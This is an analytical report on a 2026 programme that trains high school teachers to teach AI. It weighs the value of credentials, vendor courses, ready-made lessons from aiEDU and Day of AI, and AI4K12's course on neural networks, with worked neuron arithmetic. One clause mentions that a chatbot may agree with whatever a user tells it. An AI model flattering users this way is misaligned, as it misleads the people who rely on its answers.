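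Absence from one state's list doesn't prove that a credential is worthless. AI Fundamentals went on sale three months after that version of the list came out. Ohio has approved another Knowledge Pillars credential, in the web-publishing software WordPress, worth 2 points for 2026–27. The state has since replaced the list. For students graduating from 2030, it will accept only 70 standalone credentials and 21 approved bundles, according to Technical Education Post's *Ohio Overhauls High-School Credentials to Focus on What Employers Actually Value*. The new list may include AI credentials that the old one lacked, and companies had until October 31 to apply for a place.

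Employers do want AI training for their own staff. Ohio's TechCred program pays for short technical courses that employers choose, and AI credentials were the most requested in the autumn 2024 round, according to the Governor's Office of Workforce Transformation's *ICYMI*. This isn't evidence that employers would hire an 18-year-old for having taken an AI course.

### Do short credentials raise pay?

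Whether these credentials help people find work matters mainly for students who might take the same exams later, since teachers already have jobs. Two states have records good enough to follow high school students into work, and in both the answer depends heavily on which credential a student earns.

*Cheapskin Effects?* (Sultana, Andrews and Giani, 2026), the Texas study, is the larger. It tests whether certificates earned in high school bring a "sheepskin effect", economists' name for the extra pay that comes with holding a diploma, beyond what the years of schooling bring. It covers six graduating cohorts, or 1,698,846 students, and uses a statistical model that partly adjusts for differences between students that the records don't show. Credentials that the researchers class as "misaligned" brought no gain in earnings, and the students who held them had lower employment and less stable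 jobs. The gains that did appear were larger for white students, men and students from better-off families. The smaller gains for poorer students are discouraging for NAAIC, which works through community colleges, where many students have low incomes.

The Thomas B. Fordham Institute, an education think tank, has published research on Ohio students who entered high school between 2011 and 2020. Those with a credential earned 22% more than those without in the first year after high school, according to a summary by ACTE, the national association for career and technical education. They were also six percentage points more likely to graduate. The pay advantage shrank but remained in the sixth year. K-12 Dive also reports that, on average, students with credentials were less likely to attend college or finish a degree. Perhaps they already planned to go straight to work. Still, this finding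 ought to worry NAAIC more than the shrinking pay advantage, because a program meant to lead into college can't assume that a certificate makes students more likely to go.

Fordham's 2026 study, by Jay Plasman of Ohio State University, compared students who earned a credential with similar students who took related CTE courses but did not. Seven years after high school, those with credentials in construction, transportation and manufacturing were earning over 20% more. Those with arts credentials were earning 28% less, according to the Marietta Times' *Not just any credential will do* (2026). The two published summaries differ on IT, the field closest to AI. The Marietta Times lists it among the fields with negative returns, and Technical Education Post lists it among those with small positive ones. Either way, the effect was far smaller than in the trades, and the study's design can't show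 that the credentials caused any of these differences.

Ohio's IT students may have done poorly because of which credentials they took. According to TECH CORPS's *Meeting the Need for IT Credentials of Value* (2025), they earned 169,354 credentials between 2018 and 2023, of which 75% were worth one point and about 2% were worth 12. Students will pick quick exams if the school lets them, and an introductory AI certificate would be another quick exam.

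Wage gains are small for workers generally. A study quoted in All4Ed's *Credentials appendix* (2026) found that a first nondegree credential raised wages by 3.8% if it was relevant to the person's job and 1.8% if it wasn't. On a $40,000 salary, those raises come to $1,520 and $720 a year. Each further relevant credential added 1%. People early in their careers gained 6.1% from the first one, so young people may gain more from a well-chosen credential than these averages suggest.

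None of these results is specific to AI credentials. Nearly all the students in the Texas and Ohio data left high school before courses on generative AI existed, and AI Fundamentals has been on sale only since June 2026. It will take several years to find out whether students who earn it are paid more. The best guess from the older evidence is that a short, general certificate will add little to a student's pay by itself, though a harder one tied to a particular job might add more.

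### Free for teachers, paid for students

Free training for teachers is also a good way to sell exams to their students. Knowledge Pillars says it wants teachers to bring "applied AI learning and certification" into their courses. When CompTIA bought TestOut in 2023, Bowman saw a chance for the company to "enhance its presence in schools." The announcement of the teacher cohort quotes Mark Plunkett, the CompTIA executive in charge of sales.

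The companies stand to gain financially even if very few teachers become customers. CompTIA gives teachers free access to AI Fundamentals, which has a list price of $99. At that price, a class of 31 students, the average number per instructor in NAAIC's October 2025 figures, would bring in $3,069. If one teacher in 31 persuaded a school to buy the course for a single class, CompTIA would recover the full list price of the free places, which is more than they cost to provide.

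Public money can make such purchases easy. Ohio gives school districts $725 for each qualifying credential a student earns, and it set aside $16 million a year for these payments in 2025–26 and 2026–27, according to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Innovative Workforce Incentive Program*. The $725 payment is about ten times the price of a typical Knowledge Pillars exam. Florida, where Miami Dade College is, also bases some school funding on a state list of certifications, according to the copy of the statute at Counsel Stack. The AI credentials may not qualify in either state, but if they do, a district could make money from an exam that does nothing for the student. In a 2025 report, the American Enterprise Institute and the Burning Glass Institute argued for preventing this by tying public funding for credentials to "empirical evidence of labor market value," as The Washington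 Times (2025) reported.

The companies and NAAIC can fairly reply that the NSF grant would not cover the cost of these credentials. AI Fundamentals for 600 teachers would cost $59,400 at list price, and three Knowledge Pillars exams for each teacher would add $90,000 to $135,000 at OpenEd's prices. The total is more than the roughly $140,000 that would be left of the grant after paying one coordinator. Without the companies, NAAIC would have to train far fewer teachers or offer them much less.

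The training is free to teachers, but it is unclear how much of it the companies are donating, because NAAIC may be paying for some of it with its Google.org money. Companies that donate places are taking a small risk in the hope of later sales. But if NAAIC buys the places, a charity is paying to train the companies' future customers, and NAAIC should at least get a good discount on student exams in return.

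The courses may also go out of date. Much early advice on prompting was about getting around the weaknesses of particular models, and a teacher who learned those tricks in April 2026 may find many of them pointless by 2028. CompTIA says its courses stay relevant as the tools change because they are "vendor-neutral," meaning that they aren't tied to one company's product. This is partly right, since knowing how to check any chatbot's claims will be useful for a long time. But new models from any company change how people need to write prompts.

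Companies have the staff and the motive to revise their courses, which a grant ending in January 2028 does not provide. CompTIA released AI Fundamentals between its first and second teacher cohorts. Microsoft updates its AI-901 exam periodically and publishes old and new versions of the skills list side by side. But revising a course does not retrain the people who have already taken it. CompTIA describes the CompCert as a "one-time recognition", so a teacher can keep displaying a 2026 certificate without looking at the newer material.

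Schools that want a free certificate for students can use Google's multiple-choice exams on its Gemini AI, which are offered to teachers, university students and high school students. Google has a commercial interest in this, since students who learn on Gemini may keep using it. CompTIA charges for its course but has no chatbot to promote. Teachers who have finished the free training can also teach the ideas with their own materials and leave out the student exam. On present evidence, few students would lose much by this.

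## Ready-made AI lessons: aiEDU and Day of AI

For teachers who want to teach AI without a company's exam, two of NAAIC's partners, the nonprofits aiEDU and Day of AI, publish free lessons that can be used with little or no change. Through NAAIC, they also train high school teachers to use the lessons. Any teacher can get the lessons without the training, so the training is only worth the time if it makes teachers more likely to use them, or to use them well.

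### aiEDU's five evening sessions

aiEDU, short for the AI Education Project, dates from 2019. Its course for NAAIC is called Strategies for Teaching AI Readiness. aiEDU offered up to 75 places in a national cohort starting on August 4, 2026, with five online sessions on Tuesday or Thursday evenings. Between sessions, teachers were to try the material in their own classrooms. They would also review one another's work and plan how to use the lessons. MeriTalk SLG gives September 24 as the start of a second cohort. If that one had 75 places too, the two together could train a quarter of NAAIC's 600 teachers.

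The classroom tasks are the best part of this design because teachers have to try at least one lesson to have something to discuss, whereas they can pass CompTIA's test without teaching. Early August is a bad time to start, though. If the sessions were weekly, the first cohort finished in the first days of September, before some schools had opened. The September cohort had students to teach from the start.

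aiEDU's September and October newsletters (2026) cover its other teacher programs but not the NAAIC cohorts, so it is unclear how many teachers joined or finished. The closest comparison is its Trailblazer Fellowship, a 12-week course. According to aiEDU (2026), 150 teachers began the spring 2026 fellowship and 122 (81%) earned certificates. That is a good rate, but aiEDU chose the fellows from more than 600 applicants, and they receive a stipend. Its notice for the NAAIC course mentions no stipend.

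### What "AI readiness" means

aiEDU distinguishes AI readiness from AI literacy. When it published its first framework, it defined literacy as the skills and knowledge to understand AI, use it ethically and evaluate it critically, as reported in eSchool News' *aiEDU* (2024). Readiness was the ability to apply that literacy in one's work and life.

The current definition is broader. In aiEDU's *AI Readiness Framework v2.0*, people are ready when they can combine subject knowledge with "durable skills like critical thinking and collaboration" and use both alongside AI. The framework sets out what students should learn in three areas. By the end of high school, they should be able to do the following:

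- **Know Your Basics:** explain how AI models differ in their training and which tasks suit each one. This area also includes ordinary literacy, math, science and social studies.
- **Be a Critical Thinker:** decide whether AI is right for a job, check whether its output is credible, and find bias in a system and suggest remedies.
- **Lead with the Human Advantage:** work well with others, show empathy, think creatively and keep going when a problem is hard.

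aiEDU labels the first two areas "AI literacy" and only the third "AI readiness." Its reason for emphasizing general skills comes from an analysis of labor market data that it did with the Burning Glass Institute, a research group. They concluded that communication, collaboration and critical thinking were gaining value. They also expected AI to augment many technical skills, so that workers would need strong foundational skills as well as AI skills. The argument for subject knowledge is stronger still, because a student who knows no chemistry can't tell when a chatbot gets the chemistry wrong.

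But the definition of AI readiness now includes most of what a good school already tries to teach. A teacher could run a group project with no AI in it and fairly say that it builds AI readiness. Testing whether a student is "AI ready" would also be very hard, since the test would have to measure empathy and persistence as well as knowledge of AI. The definition is also broader than NAAIC's main purpose, which is to prepare technicians.

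### Using aiEDU's lessons in any subject

aiEDU's simplest materials are its Snapshots, short activities for ordinary classes. The older version, *AI Snapshots*, has 180 five-minute warmups, 45 each for English, math, science and social studies. Every warmup has a slide with a question and another with points that students may have thought of.

One of the English warmups is about software that the streaming service Twitch uses to spot banned users who return under new names. Students consider who could benefit from it and who could be harmed. The answer slide includes the possibility that Twitch might ban someone by mistake and the question of who decides what counts as "aggressive" behavior. The teacher can have students write in a journal, talk in pairs or post on a discussion board. None of this requires programming knowledge, and an English teacher could run the science warmups too.

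Some of the older warmups are out of date. One describes a chatbot that Google is developing as an alternative to search, and its question for students is whether chatbots should replace search engines. Students have now used chatbots this way for years, so a teacher would do better to ask what they have noticed.

The current activities in aiEDU's *AI Snapshots* take 10 to 20 minutes. One of them, *The AI Effect*, is for English classes. aiEDU made it with the Rithm Project, an organization concerned with human connection, to get students to think about how AI can strengthen or weaken relationships. Students sort scenarios into "Supports," "Erodes" and "Depends," and debate the ones they disagree on. For example, a scenario in which a lonely teenager confides in a chatbot would probably get votes for all three. Each student then writes personal guidelines for healthy AI use.

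The teacher gets editable slides, printed materials, tips for leading the discussion and ideas for extending it. aiEDU does not list a quiz or a scoring guide, so the teacher must judge students' understanding from the debate and the guidelines. These can show whether a student has thought about the subject, but they are weak evidence of whether the student knows how a chatbot works or why it might agree with whatever a user tells it. A high school teacher quoted by aiEDU fairly described what the lesson teaches when praising the "rich discussions about what connection means."

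aiEDU has longer materials as well. aiEDU's *Current Curriculum Offerings* includes projects of under five hours and a ten-week high school course, Introduction to Artificial Intelligence, in which students build a working application. An earlier version of the course had 35 lessons of 45 minutes each, or about 26 hours, and aiEDU wrote it for teachers of computer science, STEM and CTE, according to aiEDU's *Classroom Curricula*. It suits the teachers NAAIC is recruiting much better than the Snapshots do.

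### Day of AI and its eight hours

Day of AI began at MIT RAISE, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology program on AI and education. Schools were originally meant to spend a day on the subject, using about four hours of lessons for each age group. THE Journal's *Day of AI K–12 Curriculum Freely Available Online Anytime* (2023) describes the lessons as informational rather than technical, so that teachers of any subject could use them. More than 7,500 teachers took part in the second Day of AI, according to MIT RAISE's *2023 Day of AI Impact Report* (2023). MIT RAISE made Day of AI a separate nonprofit in August 2024.

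For NAAIC, Day of AI scheduled "curriculum deep dives" on July 28 and 29 and August 11 and 12, 2026. In Day of AI's *Professional Development*, these are hands-on walkthroughs of its lessons. MeriTalk SLG describes the NAAIC ones as "eight-hour virtual sessions," which could mean several things:

| Reading | Hours per day | Hours for one teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Each date is a separate eight-hour session | 8 | 8 for one date, 32 for all four |
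| Each pair of dates is one eight-hour session, offered twice | 4 | 8 |
| The four dates add up to eight hours | 2 | 8 |

The second reading is the most likely, although the published schedule does not settle the question. The dates fall into two pairs, each a Tuesday and a Wednesday, two weeks apart. Day of AI has also run a two-day online summer institute that lasted three hours a day. Thirty-two hours would be a very long time to spend on lessons that take students three or four. Eight hours would let teachers go through a whole unit as their students would and leave about half the time for planning.

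They would most likely start with Day of AI's *AI Foundations for High School*, which has six lessons that average 30 to 40 minutes. Students first sort systems into AI and non-AI. They then play Quick, Draw!, a Google game in which software guesses what a person is drawing, and look for biases in the data behind it. Later lessons introduce algorithms, types of machine learning, neural networks and bias. In a related Day of AI unit, *How Do Machines Learn?*, students make posters to teach others about algorithmic bias and propose fairer systems.

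### A self-portrait lesson

High school students in Boston have publicly shown their work from another Day of AI lesson, which makes it a clearer example of what students can get from this kind of material. MIT RAISE's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) describes the four-lesson unit it belongs to, which covers AI and the creative arts for ages 11 to 18. Safinah Ali, a professor at New York University, led the unit's development.

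Students make self-portraits and compare them with AI-generated ones. The aim is to get them thinking about creativity, authorship and responsible use. The comparison gives the class something specific to discuss, such as what the software changed about a student's face and why. Ali found in her workshops that a request for a picture of a "teacher" almost always produced a man, and a request for a "hungry child" almost always produced a South Asian child.

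Students from two Boston high schools showed their projects at the city's Museum of Fine Arts in June 2025. One said she felt envious when she saw unrealistic AI portraits of herself. Another had decided not to use the AI tools because of the energy and water data centers consume. Both responses were thoughtful, and the second shows that a lesson about AI can succeed with a student who refuses to use it.

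The unit's outline includes no test or scoring guide, so teachers must again judge understanding from the finished work and the discussion. They could learn more by having students predict what the software will draw for a new prompt and explain why. Students who understand that the model copies patterns from its training images should do fairly well at this, but those who have only learned that "AI is biased" will struggle to explain their predictions.

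A CTE teacher of graphic design could use this lesson almost unchanged. Day of AI's *From Data to Decision* might fit better in a class on security or public services. In this two-hour case, students examine facial recognition and "suspect scores" at a fictional airport and decide whether to trust the AI's prediction.

### What the surveys measured

The most detailed results come from separate surveys of teachers in the United States and Colombia in MIT RAISE's 2025 report. MIT RAISE created Day of AI and still works closely with it, so these are not independent evaluations. The report does not give the number of respondents in either country.

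| Measure | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 92% rated the curriculum "good" or "excellent" | 95% rated the training above average |
| Teachers' view of their own ability | Knowledge of AI rose from 3 to 4 out of 5 | Readiness to teach AI rose from 2.67 to 3.95 out of 5 |
| Use in class | 81% used the curriculum in regular class hours | More than half introduced AI topics to students |
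| Students' knowledge | Rose from 2 to 3.65 out of 5 | Not reported |

The last row is a rating rather than a test score, so it can't show whether students learned anything. People usually say they know more about a subject after their first lesson on it. MIT RAISE also lists the rating among the highlights of a teacher survey, so it isn't clear whether students rated themselves or were rated by their teachers. Only 37% of the American teachers had taught the lessons to students aged 14 or over, so the results mostly reflect younger classes.

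MIT RAISE also reports that students became more optimistic about AI, going from 2.68 to 3.81 out of 5. It is odd to present this as a success, because a good lesson on surveillance or biased hiring might reasonably make a student less optimistic.

The Colombian results are more useful for judging NAAIC because the program there worked similarly. Day of AI's staff ran 15 workshops, and teacher trainers then ran 19 more, reaching over 3,600 teachers in all. Nearly everyone liked the training, but a large minority had apparently not introduced AI to their students by the follow-up. If NAAIC's 600 teachers followed the same pattern, somewhat more than 300 would introduce AI to their students. This estimate is rough, because the Colombian workshops were in person and some of those teachers may have started later.

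aiEDU collects the same kinds of information about its fellowship. For aiEDU's *Mid-Year Impact Report* (2026), it measured satisfaction among fellows who completed the course, and asked about growth in their "AI-readiness capacity." Leaving out people who didn't finish tends to make any course look better. aiEDU also counts the students that fellows' lessons reached, and it recorded 870 downloads in the first week of its new lesson library in October 2026. Neither figure shows what a student learned.

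### Are these lessons too shallow?

One Snapshot takes 20 minutes, and the whole Day of AI foundations unit takes a few hours. *Curated Resource Collection*, an online guide to AI literacy lessons, says that courses whose lessons build on one another give students deeper knowledge, while stand-alone lessons are easier for schools to start and adapt. Students who only do stand-alone lessons may hear several times that AI can be biased without learning enough to find out whether a particular system is biased.

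The usual reply is that most students would otherwise get no AI lesson at all. Day of AI tells teachers that they don't need a computer science degree, and a history teacher could run one of these activities next week. Few teachers are ready to do much more. In a Taiwanese survey cited by MIT RAISE, more than 90% of students and teachers had used AI tools, but only 12% of the teachers felt confident that they understood how AI works.

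This is a good defense of the lessons in general, but a weaker one of their place in NAAIC's program. NAAIC's academy is for credentialed teachers of CTE and computer science. The computer science teachers already have the background that these lessons are designed not to require, and they could teach aiEDU's ten-week course instead. CTE teachers' backgrounds vary more. A nursing or welding teacher may know no more about AI than a history teacher does, so a short lesson is a sensible place for them to begin.

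Ready-made slides also can't help much when a student asks something they don't cover. If a student asks why the portrait software keeps drawing teachers as men, "it learned from biased data" is an adequate first answer. But the student may then ask how a program learns from a picture, and a teacher who has only practiced the lesson will probably have to look that up.

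## Teaching how AI models work: the AI4K12 course

Teachers who want to answer that kind of question can take AI Under the Hood, a course from AI4K12, a group that writes national guidelines for teaching AI in schools. The course began on September 15, 2026 and runs until December 15. According to MeriTalk, it covers neural networks and generative AI and includes hands-on projects.

The course lasts 13 weeks, longer than any other NAAIC has scheduled for high school teachers. It falls entirely within the school year, so teachers can try each topic on a class as they learn it. No syllabus or weekly hours could be found, so the course could meet on 13 evenings or only a few. The AI4K12 mailing list carried a message headed "Last Chance to Register" on September 2 (AI4K12, 2026), so the course probably did not fill up early.

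### AI4K12 and its Five Big Ideas

In May 2018, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, and the Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA) formed a working group to develop the guidelines. Four people wrote its founding paper, *Envisioning AI for K-12*: David Touretzky of Carnegie Mellon University, Christina Gardner-McCune of the University of Florida, Fred Martin of the University of Massachusetts Lowell, and Deborah Seehorn of CSTA's curriculum committee. Touretzky still chairs the group. NSF has funded the group since 2019, five years before NSF funded NAAIC.

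AI4K12 is best known for a 2019 poster, AI4K12's *Five Big Ideas in Artificial Intelligence*, which it has published in 15 languages. The ideas are:

1. Perception: computers use sensors, such as cameras and microphones, to perceive the world.
2. Representation and reasoning: AI systems keep some representation of the world, such as a map, and reason with it.
3. Learning: computers can learn from data by finding statistical patterns in it.
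4. Natural interaction: a system needs many kinds of knowledge to deal with people naturally, including knowledge of language.
5. Societal impact: AI can affect society for better and for worse.

Four of the five ideas are about how AI works. aiEDU's and Day of AI's lessons spend much more time on the fifth. AI Under the Hood seems to cover mostly the third idea and some of the second, since a neural network learns its own way of representing words and pictures.

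The guidelines cover each idea in four grade bands, from kindergarten to grade 12, and set out what students should know and be able to do. AI4K12 still describes them as drafts. The group has kept to its subject more strictly than most in this field. When someone posted about classroom AI products on the mailing list, Touretzky (2025) replied in *How a Superintendent Built AI Playgrounds That Make Ethical AI Classroom‑Ready* that the focus was "on teaching kids *about* AI, not on using AI to teach kids."

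### The tools

NAAIC has not named the tools for AI Under the Hood in its public schedule. AI4K12 has free ones for every topic in the course, though, and would have little reason to use others. The likeliest are these, all but one of them from AI4K12's *List of Resources*:

| Topic | Tool | What students do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Neuron Sandbox | Set the weights of a single neuron by hand |
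| Neural networks | TensorFlow Playground | Watch a small network train |
| Generative AI: text | Word Embedding Demo | See how a computer can represent words as numbers |
| Generative AI: text | Markov Chain Demo | Generate text from a simple statistical model |
| Generative AI: images | DiffusionDemo | Explore how Stable Diffusion turns a description into a picture |
| Hands-on projects | Teachable Machine | Train a program to recognize their own images or sounds |

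Some of the tools come with a lot of support. DiffusionDemo, for example, has a 52-page teaching guide, which AI4K12 released in 2025 (Touretzky, 2025, *new activity resource guide*). The guides in AI4K12's *Activity Resource Guides for Teaching Artificial Intelligence in K-12* carry a royalty-free license, so a school can adapt them. A teacher could use the tools without taking the course, as with the ready-made lessons. But the training probably matters more for the tools, because it is easy to move the sliders on a neural network demo without understanding how the network works.

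### One artificial neuron

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into an output.

Neuron Sandbox uses the simplest kind of artificial neuron, the linear threshold unit, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold and 0 if it isn't. One exercise asks whether there are ingredients for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Each input is 1 if that ingredient is in the kitchen and 0 if it isn't. With both weights at 1 and the threshold at 1.5, having both ingredients gives a sum of 2, so the unit outputs 1. Having only one gives a sum of 1, so the unit outputs 0. If a student lowers the threshold to 0.5, either ingredient is enough for the unit to output 1.

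Students find these numbers themselves in the Sandbox, but in a real network a learning algorithm finds them. For networks with many layers, the algorithm needs an output that changes smoothly with the weights. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), provides one, turning any total *z* into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a neuron estimates whether an email is spam. The first input is 1 if the email contains a link, and the second is 1 if the sender is in the user's address book. Their weights are 0.8 and −0.5, so a link raises the estimate and a known sender lowers it. There is also a bias of −0.2, a fixed amount added every time. An email with a link arrives from a stranger, so the inputs are 1 and 0:

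Sum = (0.8 × 1) + (−0.5 × 0) − 0.2 = 0.6

Output = 1 / (1 + e^−0.6) ≈ 0.65

The neuron gives a 65% chance of spam. If the email really was spam, the right answer was 1, and the error is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. Training then adjusts each weight by this rule:

Change in weight = learning rate × error × input

The learning rate, which sets the size of the step, is 1 here. The bias follows the same rule, as if its input were always 1.

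| | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight (link) | 0.8 | 1 × 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 | 1.15 |
| Second weight (known sender) | −0.5 | 1 × 0.35 × 0 = 0 | −0.5 |
| Bias | −0.2 | 1 × 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 0.6 | | about 1.3 |
| Output | 0.65 | | 0.79 |

The second weight does not change because its input was 0. Any number multiplied by 0 is 0, so this weight had no effect on the output, and changing it would not have reduced the error. The neuron can learn how much a known sender should count only from emails whose senders are in the address book.

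The rule comes from calculus and moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces a measure of error called log loss. Squared error, another common measure, would move them in the same direction but less far. A learning rate of 1 is high for most real training because one unusual email could undo much of what the neuron had learned from others.

High school students can prove for themselves that a single threshold neuron can't compute some simple rules. One example is a staircase light with two switches that is on when exactly one switch is up. For either switch alone to turn on the light, each switch's weight must be above the neuron's threshold. When both switches are down, the total is 0 and the light must be off, so the threshold can't be below 0. The two weights together must then also be above the threshold, so whatever numbers the students choose, the light stays on when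 both switches are up.

Three neurons can detect when exactly one of two switches is up. One checks whether at least one switch is up, another checks that they are not both up, and the third outputs 1 if both checks pass. This is the basic reason for connecting neurons in layers.

### From one neuron to the next word

A language model is a very large network of such units, along with some other machinery, and it predicts what comes next in a text. It works roughly like this:

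1. Software splits the text into tokens. These are fragments that may be a whole word, part of one or a punctuation mark, as Shehu, in *Journey through AI*, explained to undergraduates.
2. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, an embedding. At first, "bank" has the same numbers whether the text is about money or rivers.
3. In each layer, a step known as attention mixes in information from the other tokens, so that the numbers for "bank" come to reflect the sentence around it. Units much like the spam neuron then process the result, usually with a different function in place of the sigmoid.
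4. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities.
5. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again.

Suppose the text so far is "The nurse checked the patient's" and the only candidates are "pulse", "chart" and "invoice", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The formula raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three, which gives 67%, 24% and 9%. A real model does this for many thousands of tokens.

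Training uses the same subtraction as the spam neuron. If the next word in the training text was "chart", the right answer for "chart" is 1 and its error is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. The right answer for the other two words is 0, so their errors are −0.67 and −0.09. An algorithm called backpropagation works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to these errors, and adjusts all the weights slightly. Companies repeat this over enormous amounts of text, then train the model further to follow instructions and to do tasks whose results they can check.

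AI4K12's Markov Chain Demo is a good classroom comparison for a language model. A Markov chain also picks a likely next word, but it has no neurons. It only looks up which words followed the last word or few words in its source text, so its output soon becomes incoherent. Students can see that even a simple method can predict the next word, though poorly, and that most of a language model's ability comes from how much of the earlier text it can take into account.

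### What studies of AI4K12's materials have found

Nearly all the research on AI4K12's materials is about middle schools, and AI4K12's own members did most of it. In *Neural Networks in Middle School*, Touretzky, Chen and Pawar (2024) explain why they start with a single neuron. They consider much of the existing teaching either superficial, with complicated diagrams and little explanation, or misleading, with claims that networks "work like the brain." They also doubt the value of an activity in which students act out a network by turning a photo into line drawings and looking for shapes, because students may enjoy it but come away with only a vague idea of what the layers do.

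Their alternative has six stages, from the sandwich problem to functions that a single neuron can't compute, such as the staircase light. They think the first stage is enough for middle school if time is short. High school students can go further by drawing the line that separates a neuron's 1s from its 0s and training small networks in TensorFlow Playground.

*Learning to Think like a Neuron in Middle School* reports the most detailed test of this approach, which involved 21 seventh graders in two sections of an AI elective taught by the same teacher. Touretzky and his colleagues collected surveys, video and worksheets. The students had not yet taken algebra, and they needed more step-by-step help than the researchers had expected. By the end they understood the calculation. They had learned a method for finding the threshold and could adapt it to find the weights, which is good evidence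 that they had not simply memorized the method.

But this was a small study by the people who made the tool, and it had no comparison group because both sections used the tool. The study also didn't test whether understanding a neuron made the students better at judging what a chatbot tells them. High school students who know algebra should find the arithmetic easier.

Research on training language models in class is newer. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026), 162 students in an introductory computer science course trained a small model in a web browser. They explained why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange output before and after the brief activity, and their explanations changed. The tool was not AI4K12's, and computer science students are not typical of high schoolers. The result is still encouraging for the hands-on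 part of AI Under the Hood, since a teacher could fit an activity this short into a class period or two.

Teachers without a technical background can apparently teach this material too. AI4K12's founders helped create AI4GA, a project that began in Georgia in 2021 with a nine-week middle school elective. Its fifth group of teachers included English and social studies teachers, according to Georgia Tech's *Teachers Across Multiple States Prepare to Bring AI Lessons into the Classroom*. This is encouraging for NAAIC's CTE teachers, although participation alone doesn't show that those teachers taught the course well.

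The student numbers are less encouraging. Before this school year, the project had trained 120 teachers and reached just over 1,700 students, according to CMU School of Computer Science's *AI4MiddleSchools Expands Nationwide Effort To Prepare Students for an AI-Powered Future* (2026). That is about 14 students per teacher, less than half the 31 per teacher in NAAIC's October 2025 figures. At the project's rate, NAAIC's 600 high school teachers would reach about 8,500 students. An elective on how AI works probably attracts fewer students than a lesson added to an existing class, but it gives each student much more instruction.

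### Do students need to know how AI works?

In Government Technology's *Neuron Sandbox Gives Students a Glimpse of How GenAI Works*, Touretzky compares AI with electricity, which schools explain to children in general terms rather than saying that "magic juice" turns on the lights. Middle schools still teach that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, which is wrong in detail but useful, and he thinks a single neuron can be a similarly useful simplification for AI.

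Students who know how a model learns can also anticipate mistakes in products they have never used. If they know that training rewards likely text, they have a reason to check a reference that looks normal, because an invented reference can look just as likely as a real one. Teachers at one high school, MICDS, used this reasoning when they gave nearly all its math students a lesson on how AI works. The school's *Popping the Hood on AI* describes the aim as "healthy skepticism instead of blind trust."

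CSTA has built this view into its 2026 standards for computer science from preschool to grade 12. The 2017 standards barely covered AI, but the new ones include it throughout the subject instead of in a separate unit, as Twarek (2026) explains for CSTA in *Preparing to Create with AI*. AI4K12 helped CSTA choose the revision's priorities for AI, according to ISTE's *News & updates from GenerationAI* (2025). Course publishers are already following the new standards. CodeAI, for example, has aligned a new middle school course with them.

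The standards will affect what many students learn, but they are weak evidence that students need to learn that material. CSTA represents computer science teachers and co-sponsors AI4K12, so it was unlikely to conclude that computer science mattered less. NSF is also paying CSTA $11 million to train teachers in the computer science behind AI. The standards are for computer science classes, so they don't address what a student in a welding or nursing program should know.

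Twarek goes too far in writing that students "cannot meaningfully and responsibly create with AI" without these foundations, because plenty of people with no computer science background have made useful programs by describing what they want to a chatbot. Langreo (2026) reports in Education Week that some people now question the need to learn computer science at all, since AI has made coding much more accessible.

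The case for concentrating on use is older than chatbots. Whiteboard Advisors' *Focus on learning with technology, not about technology* (2026) takes its title from the advice of a 1997 panel. Much current teacher training follows the same principle. SREB's *Considerations for Designing AI Professional Learning for Educators* (2026), guidance from a board that advises southern states on education, is about helping teachers use AI ethically and effectively. OpenAI's *Helping K–12 educators build practical AI skills* (2026) describes a planned summer event to take teachers "from curiosity to practical use." OpenAI has an interest in more people using AI, as CSTA does in more people studying computer science.

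But the argument for use doesn't depend on who makes it. Judging a chatbot's answer mostly takes knowledge of the subject and the habit of checking. A nursing student needs a drug reference to catch a chatbot's error about a dose, and knowing about weights and biases will not help. A little knowledge of the mechanism can even mislead students. Those who learn that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" may wrongly conclude that it can't do mathematics. Employers also seem to want people who can judge a chatbot's answers, if Noelle Russell of Miami Dade's employer panel is typical.

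Most computer science teachers spend only a few hours a year on AI, according to the 2025 survey that Twarek cites. In the same survey, 81% said that a basic computer science education should include "using and learning about" AI, so most apparently don't think they have to choose between the two. Only 42% felt equipped to teach about AI.

A teacher with a few hours could reasonably spend one on training data and next-word prediction, and the rest on checking real AI answers in the students' own subject. The arithmetic of a neuron can be reserved for students considering a technical AI degree, who will need it and are better off finding out in high school whether they enjoy it. Teachers should learn more about how the models work than they plan to teach, because students will ask.

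No published study appears to have compared the two approaches directly, although such a study would not be hard to run. Researchers could give similar classes the same number of hours, with one group learning how models work and the other practicing using and checking them. Both groups would then look for errors in chatbot answers on an unfamiliar topic. NAAIC is in a good position to organize this because some of its teachers are already taking AI Under the Hood and others took CompTIA's prompting course. It would have to assign the lessons at random, because teachers who choose a 13-week course on neural networks probably differ from those who choose a short one on prompts.

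## Whether training teachers changes what students learn

A training course helps students only if teachers enroll, finish, learn something useful and then teach it, and if their students learn from those lessons. NAAIC also hopes that some of these students will go on to an AI program at a community college. It has published almost nothing about what happens after the training.

### From 600 teachers to their students

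NAAIC will lose some teachers at every step, probably the most between finishing a course and teaching AI. To teach it, a teacher needs room in the syllabus and often permission from the school. In Campos and Singleton's (2026) *AI Diffusion Gaps*, a national survey of 1,254 principals, 58% said their school had no written policy on generative AI. In *Training High School STEM Teachers in Generative AI for Classroom Use* (2026), Northeastern University's Ibrahim Zeid, who trains high school teachers around Boston, lists district policies and reluctant administrators among the main obstacles.

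The percentages below are all assumptions, chosen to show how the losses multiply. The ratio of 31 students per teacher comes from NAAIC's October 2025 figures for colleges.

| Step | Cautious assumption | Number left | Hopeful assumption | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers enroll | | 600 | | 600 |
| They finish the course | 50% | 300 | 80% | 480 |
| They learn enough to teach some of it | 80% | 240 | 90% | 432 |
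| They teach it | 50% | 120 | 75% | 324 |
| Students in their classes | 31 each | 3,720 | 31 each | 10,044 |
| Students learn something lasting | 40% | 1,488 | 60% | 6,026 |
| Students choose an AI program | 1% | 15 | 3% | 181 |

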